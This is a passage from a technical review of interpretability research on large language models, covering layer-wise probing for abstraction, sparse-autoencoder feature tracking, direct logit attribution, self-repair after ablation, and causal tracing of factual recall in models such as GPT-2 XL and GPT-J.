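Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, notes that most layer-by-layer studies used older models, often BERT. He probed the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B with very short texts such as "An apple". For 300 objects, he tested 20 properties that people had listed, such as "is edible" or "is a fruit". Accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7, both in the residual stream and in the feed-forward updates, then declined before rising slightly in the final layers.

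Relations between two items peaked later, in layers 8 to 12. In one test, the probe predicted how likely people thought an object was to be found in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. In another, it predicted whether an animal would eat a food. Bogdan trained this probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or vice versa, so that it could not succeed by learning which foods go with which animals.

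He also compared valid analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", with versions that swapped the last two items. Each half of a swapped version still contains a related pair, so the error shows only when the halves are compared. Accuracy peaked in layers 10 to 15, which overlaps with the range for relations. With only 50 analogies, this is weak evidence for a further step from relations to analogies. The gap between single items and relations is clearer.

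Even that gap may have more to do with distance than with abstraction, because the model needs attention to combine two items. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the short texts and probed the last word, the peaks moved to deeper layers, even for properties of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible, which are no more abstract when the object appeared 100 words earlier. He describes this as compression of earlier text, possibly without meaningful abstraction.

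The tests also give little support to the idea that syntax comes before semantics. Past, present and future tense were easiest to tell apart in layers 3 to 5, which is the middle of the range for item meanings. The difference between simple and perfect tenses became steadily easier to read until layer 14 and stayed easy to read through the final layer. Bogdan considered the grammar results inconclusive.

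In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33, with a marked dip between. The second peak lies at about the same relative depth as the single peak for relations in the small model, roughly 30% to 40% of the way up. It also falls close to the layers where information from before the filler was easiest to read. Bogdan speculates that the model may have one hierarchy for short phrases and another for the wider text, or that it may return to the phrases after processing their context. He saw the same double peak in Qwen-2.5-72B but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, so size alone doesn't produce it.

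### A middle stage or no fixed layer

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about where abstract content forms. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places it in a middle stage. They tested whether this content was independent of wording in five models: three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B.

Their test sequences followed six rules, including ABBA and ABAB. For each rule, they built 20 sequences from one set of words and 20 from a second set that shared no words with the first. Each sequence contained two complete examples of its rule and the first three words of a third. They trained a probe to identify the rule using one set of words and tested it on the other, so familiarity with particular words could not help. Guessing would be right about one time in six.

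In all five models, the probe performed best in intermediate layers. In roughly the same layers, a second probe was worse at identifying the last word the model had read. The residual stream vectors for the two sets of words also became arranged more similarly, which suggests that the model was organising them by rule.

This is good evidence that some layers write content that doesn't depend on wording, but "middle stage" is a loose description. The region lay fairly early in Qwen3-4B, spread over more layers in Qwen3-14B, and was less distinct in Gemma. Zhang and colleagues accept any of these patterns as support as long as the region isn't at the edge, which makes the claim hard to refute. They also applied their rule probe to each layer's update rather than to the stream. If the probe does worse on late updates, late layers write less about the rule, but the stream may still contain it.

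To recognise the ABBA pattern, a model has to compare words at different positions, which requires attention. It can't retrieve the pattern from stored facts about cats or pigs. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B solving maths problems, Zhang and colleagues measured how much information pairs of components carry jointly that neither carries alone. With feed-forward updates only, this measure changed gradually with depth. When they included attention, the middle layers stood out more sharply. Removing the attention heads with the most joint processing lowered accuracy on maths problems more than removing random heads. So these heads matter for reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that the answers depend on the kind of rule representation the probe found.

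Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, conclude instead that models combine words into larger meanings across many layers, not at any fixed one. They studied GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. At a chosen layer, they replaced the separate vectors for the tokens of a word or phrase with one combined vector. If the model already treats the word or phrase as a unit at that layer, the replacement should barely affect its answers. They tested this by having the models name a word from its definition, give a synonym or give a more general term, using only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

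The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when they averaged the tokens of each word during the definition task.

| Depth of the change | GPT-2 Large | Gemma-2B | Qwen-3B | Llama3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.2 | 23.5 | 12.3 | 25.0 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 31.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

In all of these four models except Gemma-2B, the harm shrinks steadily with depth, much as you would expect from a steady build-up. Aljaafari and colleagues argue against a steady build-up, but they base this more on fluctuations between layers and on the synonym and general-term tasks, where merging whole phrases caused sharp losses.

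The model takes its answer from the last position in the text, and attention moves information there across the layers. By the top layers, the vectors of earlier words hardly matter, whether or not the model has combined them. So even if disrupting those vectors does less harm at higher layers, that doesn't prove the model composes meaning gradually.

A control experiment gives a better indication that words become units. Aljaafari and colleagues compared merging the tokens of each word with merging random groups of tokens in a version of Llama3-3B fine-tuned on the task. When they merged tokens a quarter of the way through the layers, accuracy was 68.9% with real words and 39.0% with random groups. Three-quarters of the way through, it was 85.1% and 77.1%, respectively. Tokens of the same word are therefore more interchangeable than random ones, as one would expect if the model had partly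 combined them.

But the combination is far from complete. Keeping only the last token of each word in Llama3-8B lowered accuracy by 94.6 points at a quarter of the depth and by 60.4 points at three-quarters. This complicates the idea that a word's meaning collects at its last token, at least for the ordinary words in a definition.

The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because a model can represent a rule at its current position, independently of wording, while still keeping the tokens of earlier words separate. Neither study shows abstraction increasing smoothly from the bottom layer to the top.

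### Following features from layer to layer

A probe detects only the properties researchers thought to test. Sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's vector into learned features, allow a more open-ended comparison between layers. Researchers can train one at each layer, look for the same feature in later layers, and see where it disappears or changes.

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired features across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B by the similarity of their weights, after correcting for the growth of the residual stream. They then had a language model compare the descriptions of the features in each pair. From layer 10 upwards, features kept a similar meaning for about five layers. Below layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning, but this may be an artefact, because the matching worked better between autoencoders that used similar numbers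 of features at once, and those for the first five layers varied widely, from 59 to 141 on average.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, asked where each feature in the same model comes from. For every feature in the stream after a layer, they looked for the most similar feature in each of the stream before that layer, the feed-forward update and the attention update. A feature with a close match only in the earlier stream was probably carried over. If the only close match was in an update, the layer probably created the feature. Close matches in both the earlier stream and an update suggest the layer processed an existing feature.

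Many features up to layer 5 had no clear origin. The mix of origins was fairly stable from layers 6 to 15, and from layer 16 more and more features came from the residual stream below. Feed-forward layers created fewer new features after layer 18. This fits the accumulation account for roughly the first two-thirds of the model, but not for the rest, where most of the content was already present. However, the method matches each feature to only the closest one in each place, so it can't show several earlier features merging into one, which is how one might expect a more abstract feature to form.

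The sharpest change seems to come between the first and second layers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found that 86.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small's first layer had no close match in the second, compared with 16.0% from the second layer to the third. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 82.8% and 51.9%, and they fell below 5% in later layers. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of the features that respond to just one word were in the first layer.

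So these models move away from word identity within a layer or two, which agrees with Oskin's finding that the bottom layers of a small GPT-2-style model erase the input word from its original directions. Later changes are harder to judge because Cho and colleagues counted a cosine of 0.3 as a close match, and two directions that similar can still differ a great deal. Features could therefore change considerably over several layers and still count as close matches.

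Failed matches are also hard to interpret, since a feature can be missing from one autoencoder simply because that autoencoder divided up the vector differently (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). According to the same paper, a general feature such as "starts with the letter L" may not activate on the word "lion" because the autoencoder has a separate feature for lions. The general feature then looks narrower than the model's own representation, so a change in how the autoencoder splits features could be mistaken for a change in abstraction.

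Comparing directions works less well between distant layers, because each layer arranges its vectors differently. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead compares the texts that activate the features. The method takes the tokens on which each feature fires most strongly, represents them as vectors from one shared layer, and calculates how far one feature's weighted set of vectors would have to move to become the other's. This matched features more accurately than comparing directions, for both neighbouring and distant layers. But because the method only measures when features fire, two features that respond to the same text can count as similar even if they affect later layers differently.

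### Why many measures peak before the top

Most of the probes gave curves that rise and then fall with depth. They rise because a model has to join the pieces of a word and bring in context before it can represent a phrase as a whole. In the last layers, the model has to turn its representations into scores for particular tokens. A property such as edibility may help it choose a token, but training doesn't reward keeping that property in a form that a probe can easily read from the final vector.

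Growth of the residual stream may also cause part of the fall, since it can make earlier content harder to read even if nothing has removed it.

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, studied where representations peak in usefulness for new data. They fine-tuned models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B on several tasks and estimated how much information each layer's vector contains about the correct next token. The estimate typically rose through the early and middle layers, peaked before the last few, and then fell. In GPT-2 models with too few layers, it kept rising to the final layer.

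One task used sequences of ten numbers that increase by a fixed step and wrap around at a number K. With K = 5 and a step of 2, for example, a sequence starting at 1 continues 3, 0, 2, 4. GPT-2 Small learned to predict the tenth number with K = 13, and the researchers then tested it with other values of K. They also took an answer directly from each layer. The estimate peaked at 0.33 in layers 10 and 11 of 12, so this "middle" peak is close to the final layer.

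| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, K = 13 | Accuracy, other K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 40.7% |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41.4% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that layers around the peak hold knowledge that generalises, while the last layers memorise the training task. The drop from 56.9% to 42.9% on unfamiliar sequences is consistent with this conclusion. But layer 8 got 40.7% of the unfamiliar sequences right and none of the familiar ones, which suggests a shortcut. With K = 5, the tenth number always equals the fifth, so the model can copy it. If the test drew K and the step evenly, nearly half of the unfamiliar sequences repeat in this way, while sequences with K = 13 never do within ten numbers. Copying could account for most of the success on unfamiliar sequences at every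 layer except layer 10.

The information estimate is also misleading near the output. It halves in the last layer, but accuracy on familiar sequences stays at 100%, so that layer must still contain the answer. The estimate depends on how well the distances between a layer's vectors match the distances between the embeddings of the correct answers, and the last layer can change the distances between its vectors without losing the answer.

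Even with these reservations, the claim that higher layers are more abstract doesn't hold for whole models. Relations between items tend to become readable in later layers than single items do, and some middle layers write content that doesn't depend on wording, but this trend toward abstraction often weakens or reverses before the output. Generality, the most ordinary sense of "abstract", may follow yet another pattern, since Bogdan found that category membership, such as being a fruit, was among the easiest item properties to read in the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B.

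The fall in abstraction is hard to explain with the simplest version of the accumulation account. If every feed-forward layer added associations that made the content more abstract, abstraction should keep rising to the last layer. Explaining the fall requires late layers that cancel earlier content, crowd it out or turn it into a choice of word, and none of these processes consists of retrieving more associations.

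## Direct effects on the output and how later layers compensate

A probe can show that a layer's vector contains a property, but not how much the layer contributes to the word the model predicts. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split a word's score into each update's contribution. One can also remove an update and measure how far the score falls, but this often gives a different value for the update's contribution.

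### Splitting a score into shares

The method for computing shares is direct logit attribution. A "logit" is a word's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. To get it, the model multiplies the final vector by the word's output vector, e_w, and divides by the normalisation divisor, σ:

s(w) = e_w·x(L) / σ

Writing out the final vector as the embedding plus all the updates gives

s(w) = [e_w·x(0) + e_w·a(1) + e_w·m(1) + … + e_w·a(L) + e_w·m(L)] / σ

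If we hold σ at its value from the full run, the feed-forward layer at depth l contributes exactly e_w·m(l)/σ to the score, and the contributions from the embedding, attention and feed-forward layers add up to the full score. In the toy model, where σ is 3.61, "dog" scores 0.83, of which attention contributes 0.28, the feed-forward layer 0.55 and the embedding nothing.

These raw shares can mislead, because adding the same number to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that GPT-2's raw score for the predicted word is around −100, an offset with no meaning of its own. Researchers therefore usually subtract the average score over the vocabulary, or take the difference between the scores of two candidate words. In the toy model, subtracting the average of "cat" and "dog" leaves attention and the feed-forward layer with shares of 0.14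 each, and the embedding with −0.14. The feed-forward layer supplied two-thirds of the raw score for "dog", but it added much of that amount to "cat" as well.

A component's share can also be large for reasons that have little to do with the text. Oskin found that components push for and against a random word in almost equal amounts. About half of this pushing in GPT-2, and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen, is a constant that each component adds at every position, so it helps to compare a component's share with its average on other texts.

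### Recalling a fact by adding partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) used direct logit attribution to study how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, including sports, capital cities and universities, and kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. They also listed other facts about each subject, such as "Rome" for the Colosseum, and other answers of the right type, such as "Spain".

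Some attention heads draw mainly on the subject's tokens and raise the output scores of facts about the subject, whether or not those facts answer the prompt. For example, they raise the score of "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads draw on the words that state the relation and raise the scores of many countries or many sports regardless of the subject, while mixed heads do both.

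The feed-forward layers at the last token behave much like the relation heads. Together, these layers raise the scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one, and the subject has little effect on which scores they raise most. Chughtai and colleagues attributed 18% of the correct answer's score to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to feed-forward layers, after leaving out several components that lower that score.

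The invented scores below show how such a sum can still pick the right answer.

| Source | Italy | Spain | Rome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject heads | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layers | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 4.5 | 3 |

Italy easily gets the highest score because it is the only word that every row raises, although no single row favors it over both Rome and Spain. The subject heads don't distinguish it from Rome, the relation heads don't distinguish it from Spain, and the feed-forward layers slightly favor Spain. If these were the only three words, Italy would have a probability of 84% without the feed-forward row and 91% with it, because that row lowers Rome's probability by more than it raises Spain's.

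Chughtai and colleagues checked how much each mechanism matters by removing only its direct contribution to the scores, leaving the input to later layers unchanged. They measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Removing the feed-forward layers' direct contribution raised the loss by 483% for prompts about sports and 105% for prompts about sports leagues. Removing the subject heads' contribution raised it by only 17% for sports. The feed-forward layers clearly matter, but the exact percentages are not reliable because the test used 15 prompts about sports and six about leagues.

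These results support part of the accumulation account. At the last token, the feed-forward layers add associations with the relation "country of", not with the Colosseum. If feed-forward layers also supply the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy, they probably do so earlier, at the subject's token. These roles may also change with model size. In Pythia-6.9B, relation heads often favoured the correct answer because attention had already carried information about the subject to the words that state the relation.

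It is unclear how the feed-forward layers get the relation. Chughtai and colleagues guess that they respond either to the output of the relation heads or to information about the relation already in the stream. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, a relevant study from April 2026, Popovič and Färber gave four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models texts with two names blanked out and examined the vectors just before the model filled in the second name. They trained a linear probe on five examples of each of five relations, then tested whether it could identify which relation connected the names.

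In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe was right 91.1% of the time when it used the separate contributions of the attention heads, and 90.0% of the time when those contributions were passed through the feed-forward layers. So the probe can already decode the relation from the attention heads' contributions, and the feed-forward layers don't make it easier to decode.

With only the contributions that came from the first name's last token, accuracy rose from 64.6% before the feed-forward layers to 71.6% after them. The feed-forward layers may have added knowledge about the relation, or the extra information may have come in through the gates of their neurons. Popovič and Färber held these gates at their values from the full run, which depend on the whole text. The study also measured only what a probe can read, so it doesn't show whether this information changes the model's answer.

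### When removal does less harm than expected

Suppose a layer adds 3 points to the right answer's score. If every other update stayed the same, removing the layer would lower the score by 3, which is the layer's direct effect. But removing the layer also changes the input to later layers, so their updates change too. If they contribute 2 more points as a result, the score falls by only 1, which is the total effect.

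Those 2 points have two possible explanations. A later layer may have been subtracting 2 points in the intact model and stopped once the answer was weaker. In that case, the two layers together added only 1 point, and the direct share of 3 overstates the first layer's effect. Alternatively, a later layer that contributed nothing in the intact model may have started adding 2 points. Then the first layer did supply 3 points in the intact model, which is more than the small fall in the score suggests.

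McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both patterns in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this did less harm than the direct effect suggests, although one would expect it to do at least as much, since later layers may also lose input they need.

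In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. Researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many late feed-forward layers also compensated. They normally lower the leading word's score, but they lowered it less after an attention layer that had raised it was removed.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. When the researchers removed attention layer 23, the size of its direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated, and feed-forward layers provided nearly all of that compensation. The early layers, by contrast, had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

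The Chinchilla model developed such backups without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Some researchers had suspected that dropout causes models to learn them, but there must be another cause. The negative effect of the late feed-forward layers fits with the suppression neurons found in the final layers of other models.

### Partial and noisy repair

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers while the model recalled facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They measured

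self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In experiments on several model families, later layers partly compensated when a head was removed, but this self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, later parts of the model made up for more than the head had contributed, so the prediction improved without it. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relationship between the direct effect and the change in the score. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor guide to any one case.

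Some of the repair needs no response from later layers at all, and it occurs even for heads in the last layer. A head that favours the right word often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the final vector shorter, and normalisation then raises the scores that remain. If S is the divisor before removal and S′ the divisor after it,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

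Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% difference in the divisor makes up for more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this figure rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

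Feed-forward neurons provide some of the remaining compensation. In the last feed-forward layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many such neurons had been lowering the answer's score and lowered it less after the head was removed. The neurons that compensated varied with the text, and many others made small changes that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be a by-product of iterative inference, in which later layers correct whatever error remains in the prediction.

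### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Much of the research on backups uses sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. Tests that remove one head at a time would therefore miss much of what these heads can do.

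Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is the release of an opposition that already exists in the intact model. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons account for just over half of the verdict's strength. The researchers weakened this signal step by step and measured the contribution of later units, such as neurons and parts of attention heads. A backup that switches on only after a failure should show no change at first and then a sudden rise. Instead, most contributions followed a nearly straight line:

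E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when the signal points to the wrong verdict. A unit with a negative slope γ contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. The study tested only units with words for truth or falsity in their vocabulary projections, so these proportions may not hold for other units.

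The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task, but a backup can still look dormant in the intact model while responding to the signal. For example, a unit with an own value of 2 and a γ of −2 contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 points when λ is 0. In the name task, seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that the intervention could affect followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

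Layers also oppose each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared each layer's total update with the next layer's on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers' updates tended to point in partly opposite directions, mainly in the first two-thirds of the model. Most of this opposition came from the feed-forward layers.

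Doubling one layer's update made the next layer oppose it more. Removing the update could make the next layer write partly in the missing direction, though such a large change may also trigger other kinds of repair. A layer's direct share can therefore include content that the next layer immediately removes. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so direct attribution may mislead less there than in many newer models.

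### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how compensation changes with model size, using the name task and six Pythia models. They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the name to cut the direct contribution to the right name's lead by roughly 0.8 points.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the right name's lead |
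| --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the three smaller models, later layers more than made up for the loss, so the lead grew slightly. In the three larger ones, over half of the loss reached the output. One reason is that the larger models suppress the leading name less to begin with, so they have less suppression to remove. Two heads that hold back the leading name reduce its lead by 1.1 points in the smallest model, but only 0.2 in the largest. Other attention heads also made up for less of the loss in the larger models, though they still made up for some of it. When the researchers kept selected backup heads in the largest model from responding, the lead fell by a further 0.30.

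Self-repair may therefore be less of a problem for removal experiments on larger models than the early work on GPT-2 Small suggested. But this evidence comes from a single task, and size can't be the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues saw about 70% of the loss restored in a model with 7 billion parameters. They removed whole layers and tested factual recall, and either could explain the difference.

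### What agreement and disagreement mean

When an update's direct share is 3 points and removing it lowers the score by about 3, most of its effect is probably direct, though later layers may have responded with changes that cancelled out. We also can't tell from this match where the content came from. A feed-forward layer that strongly raises the score for "Italy" may have retrieved the answer from its weights or amplified what attention had already brought in.

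A large direct effect with a small total effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. To find out why the two effects differ, researchers can check whether later components lower the answer's logit in the intact model, hold those components at their normal outputs while removing the first one, or remove suspected backups along with it. Sometimes the component is unnecessary. In transformers that search for a formula to fit a set of numbers, *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) found that direct logit attribution selects many more components than patching shows to be needed.

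A small direct effect with a large total effect suggests that later layers depend on the update, as later layers in Chinchilla depend on early ones. It could also mean that removing the update left the residual stream in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the update with one from another prompt, rather than with zeros, reduces that risk because zeros can change the normalisation a great deal.

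Updates at the subject's token never have a direct effect on the answer, because the model computes the next word's scores from the last token's vector. Information that a feed-forward layer adds at the Colosseum's token can raise the score of "Italy" only if attention later carries it to the last token. Direct logit attribution therefore assigns these updates a score of zero, even if the fact came from them.

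## Removing feed-forward updates while a model recalls facts

To test whether the feed-forward layers at the subject's token supply facts, researchers have to change their outputs and check whether the model can still answer. These experiments are the main causal evidence for the view that feed-forward updates build up meaning across layers.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, completes factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They ran the model three times on each of 1,000 statements. In the clean run, the model read the sentence normally and they saved its internal vectors. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model could no longer tell what the sentence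 was about. The last run had the same noise, but they put back the clean vector at one token and one layer. The gain from doing so is that vector's indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one clean vector) − P(Seattle, with noise)

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers then restored only the feed-forward updates or only the attention updates, over several neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, feed-forward updates recovered up to 6.6 points and attention updates only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the sentence.

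Meng and colleagues also tested whether a clean vector's effect depends on the feed-forward layers above it. They restored the vector at one layer but held all later feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values, which they call severing. Clean vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. So a low-layer vector helps only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it, and a higher-layer vector already contains what those layers would have added. They saw no such change when they severed attention instead.

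They concluded that each middle feed-forward layer detects the subject and adds stored properties of it. These properties add up at the subject's last token, and attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the sentence. This applies the accumulation account to facts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and finds that the effects of severing feed-forward layers and severing attention differ most in layers 3 to 10.

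However, causal tracing doesn't show that the restored updates contain facts. A clean feed-forward update also gives later layers information about which subject the sentence is about. If restoring the update brings back the answer "Seattle", it may have supplied the city, or only enough information about the Space Needle for another part of the model to supply the city.

### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

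In their 2023 study, Geva and colleagues removed updates instead of restoring them. Their main example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They used 1,209 such prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" first tests when information reaches the last token of a prompt, such as "by" in "Beats Music is owned by". Only attention can carry information there from other tokens, so the paper blocks the last token from attending to the subject in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 at a time (five in GPT-J). In the middle and upper layers, this lowers the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowers it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information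 from "is owned" before it receives information from "Beats Music".

Part of this damage is unrelated to factual recall. GPT-style models rely heavily on the first token of any text, whatever it is, and in this example the subject comes first. When the researchers left the link to the first token open, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. The prediction usually stayed intact if the last token could still attend to the end of the subject's name, here "Music", and usually got much worse if it couldn't.

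They next looked at what the vector at "Music" contains by the time attention collects it. For each subject, they gathered Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, split them into tokens, and removed duplicates, very short tokens and common words. About 1,150 tokens per subject remained for GPT-2. They then applied vocabulary projection to the subject's vector at each layer:

attributes rate = (top 50 tokens that are on the subject's list) / 50

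Fifty tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would include about one from the list. At the subject's last token, the share from the list rose through the layers to nearly 50%, or about 25 of 50 tokens. The embeddings can't explain this rise, because the average of a subject's token embeddings had a share of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

The researchers tested where the associated words came from by setting updates at the subject's last token to zero for ten consecutive layers. They then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Zeroing early feed-forward updates lowered the rate by about 88% on average, which would leave about three of the 25 words. Zeroing attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. GPT-J gave similar results. The researchers conclude that subject enrichment comes mainly from early feed-forward layers.

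The model still has to extract "Apple" from everything it associates with Beats Music. The researchers counted an extraction whenever the top word of an update to the last token matched the model's final answer.

| Prompts with an extraction in at least one layer | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| By feed-forward layers | 31.3% | 41.0% |

With the last token blocked from attending to the subject, attention extracted the answer in only 30.2% of GPT-2 prompts. At extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of the subject's vector, and attention moved it to first place, so attention did more than copy the subject's strongest association.

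Some attention heads seem to store answers in their own weights. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, a head's weights linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. For such facts, the early feed-forward layers may only need to identify the subject, with the head supplying the answer.

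### What the knockout removes

The 88% fall shows that the associated words depend on the early feed-forward layers, but not that those layers retrieved them. The bottom layers also combine separate tokens into a recognisable name, and, as with any knockout, the altered vector may disrupt processing in the layers above. If those later layers can no longer identify Beats Music, they can't retrieve facts about it. The attributes rate would then fall sharply even if every fact were in layers 11 to 40.

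The attention knockout is a partial control. It shows that removing ten consecutive updates doesn't always make the attributes rate collapse. But the comparison is fair only if the two kinds of update are about equally large, and the early feed-forward updates may be larger. A better control would replace the feed-forward updates with those for another company instead of zeros. An even better one would remove only the neurons that promote a subject's attributes and compare the result with removing equally active neurons that don't.

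Geva and colleagues found neurons that promote words related to the subject by taking the 100 neurons that contributed most to each early update and looking through their top words. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, a neuron in layer 4 promoted "violin", "opera" and "composer". For Beats Music, a neuron in layer 20 promoted "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud". The accumulation account predicts sub-updates like these, but the researchers picked the examples by hand and left the question of how common they are to later work.

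The attributes rate is also a loose measure of knowledge, because it counts any word that appears near the subject in Wikipedia. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Museum". For the hockey player Mark Messier, they included two of his teams, "Canucks" and "Oilers", but also "Leafs" and "Islanders", which he never played for. Much of what builds up is therefore loose associations with the subject rather than facts about it.

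Nor do these words become more abstract. The table gives some of GPT-2's top words for two subjects.

| Layer | Mark Messier | iPod Classic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | Jr, Sr, era, senior, stars | Edition, Series, Mini, version |
| 35 | Hockey, NHL, Rangers, Canucks | iPod, Bluetooth, Apple, iPhone |
| 40 | NHL, Hockey, retired, Toronto | iPod, headphone, Bluetooth, speakers |

At layer 25, the words would suit almost any man with a common name or any product with several versions. By layer 35, they concern one sport and one company, so the content has, if anything, become more specific. Some of the associations are categories, since "hockey" is a broader idea than "Messier", but the attributes rate counts "hockey" and "Toronto" equally.

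Another experiment links enrichment to the answer more directly. In later layers, the researchers replaced the subject's vectors that attention reads with its vectors from early in the model, as though enrichment had stopped there. This lowered the extraction rate in GPT-2 by up to half. Replacing the other words' vectors in the same way had a weaker effect. So attention relies on what the early and middle layers do to the subject, although this test doesn't separate the feed-forward updates from the attention updates in those layers.

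### Early attention in Qwen models

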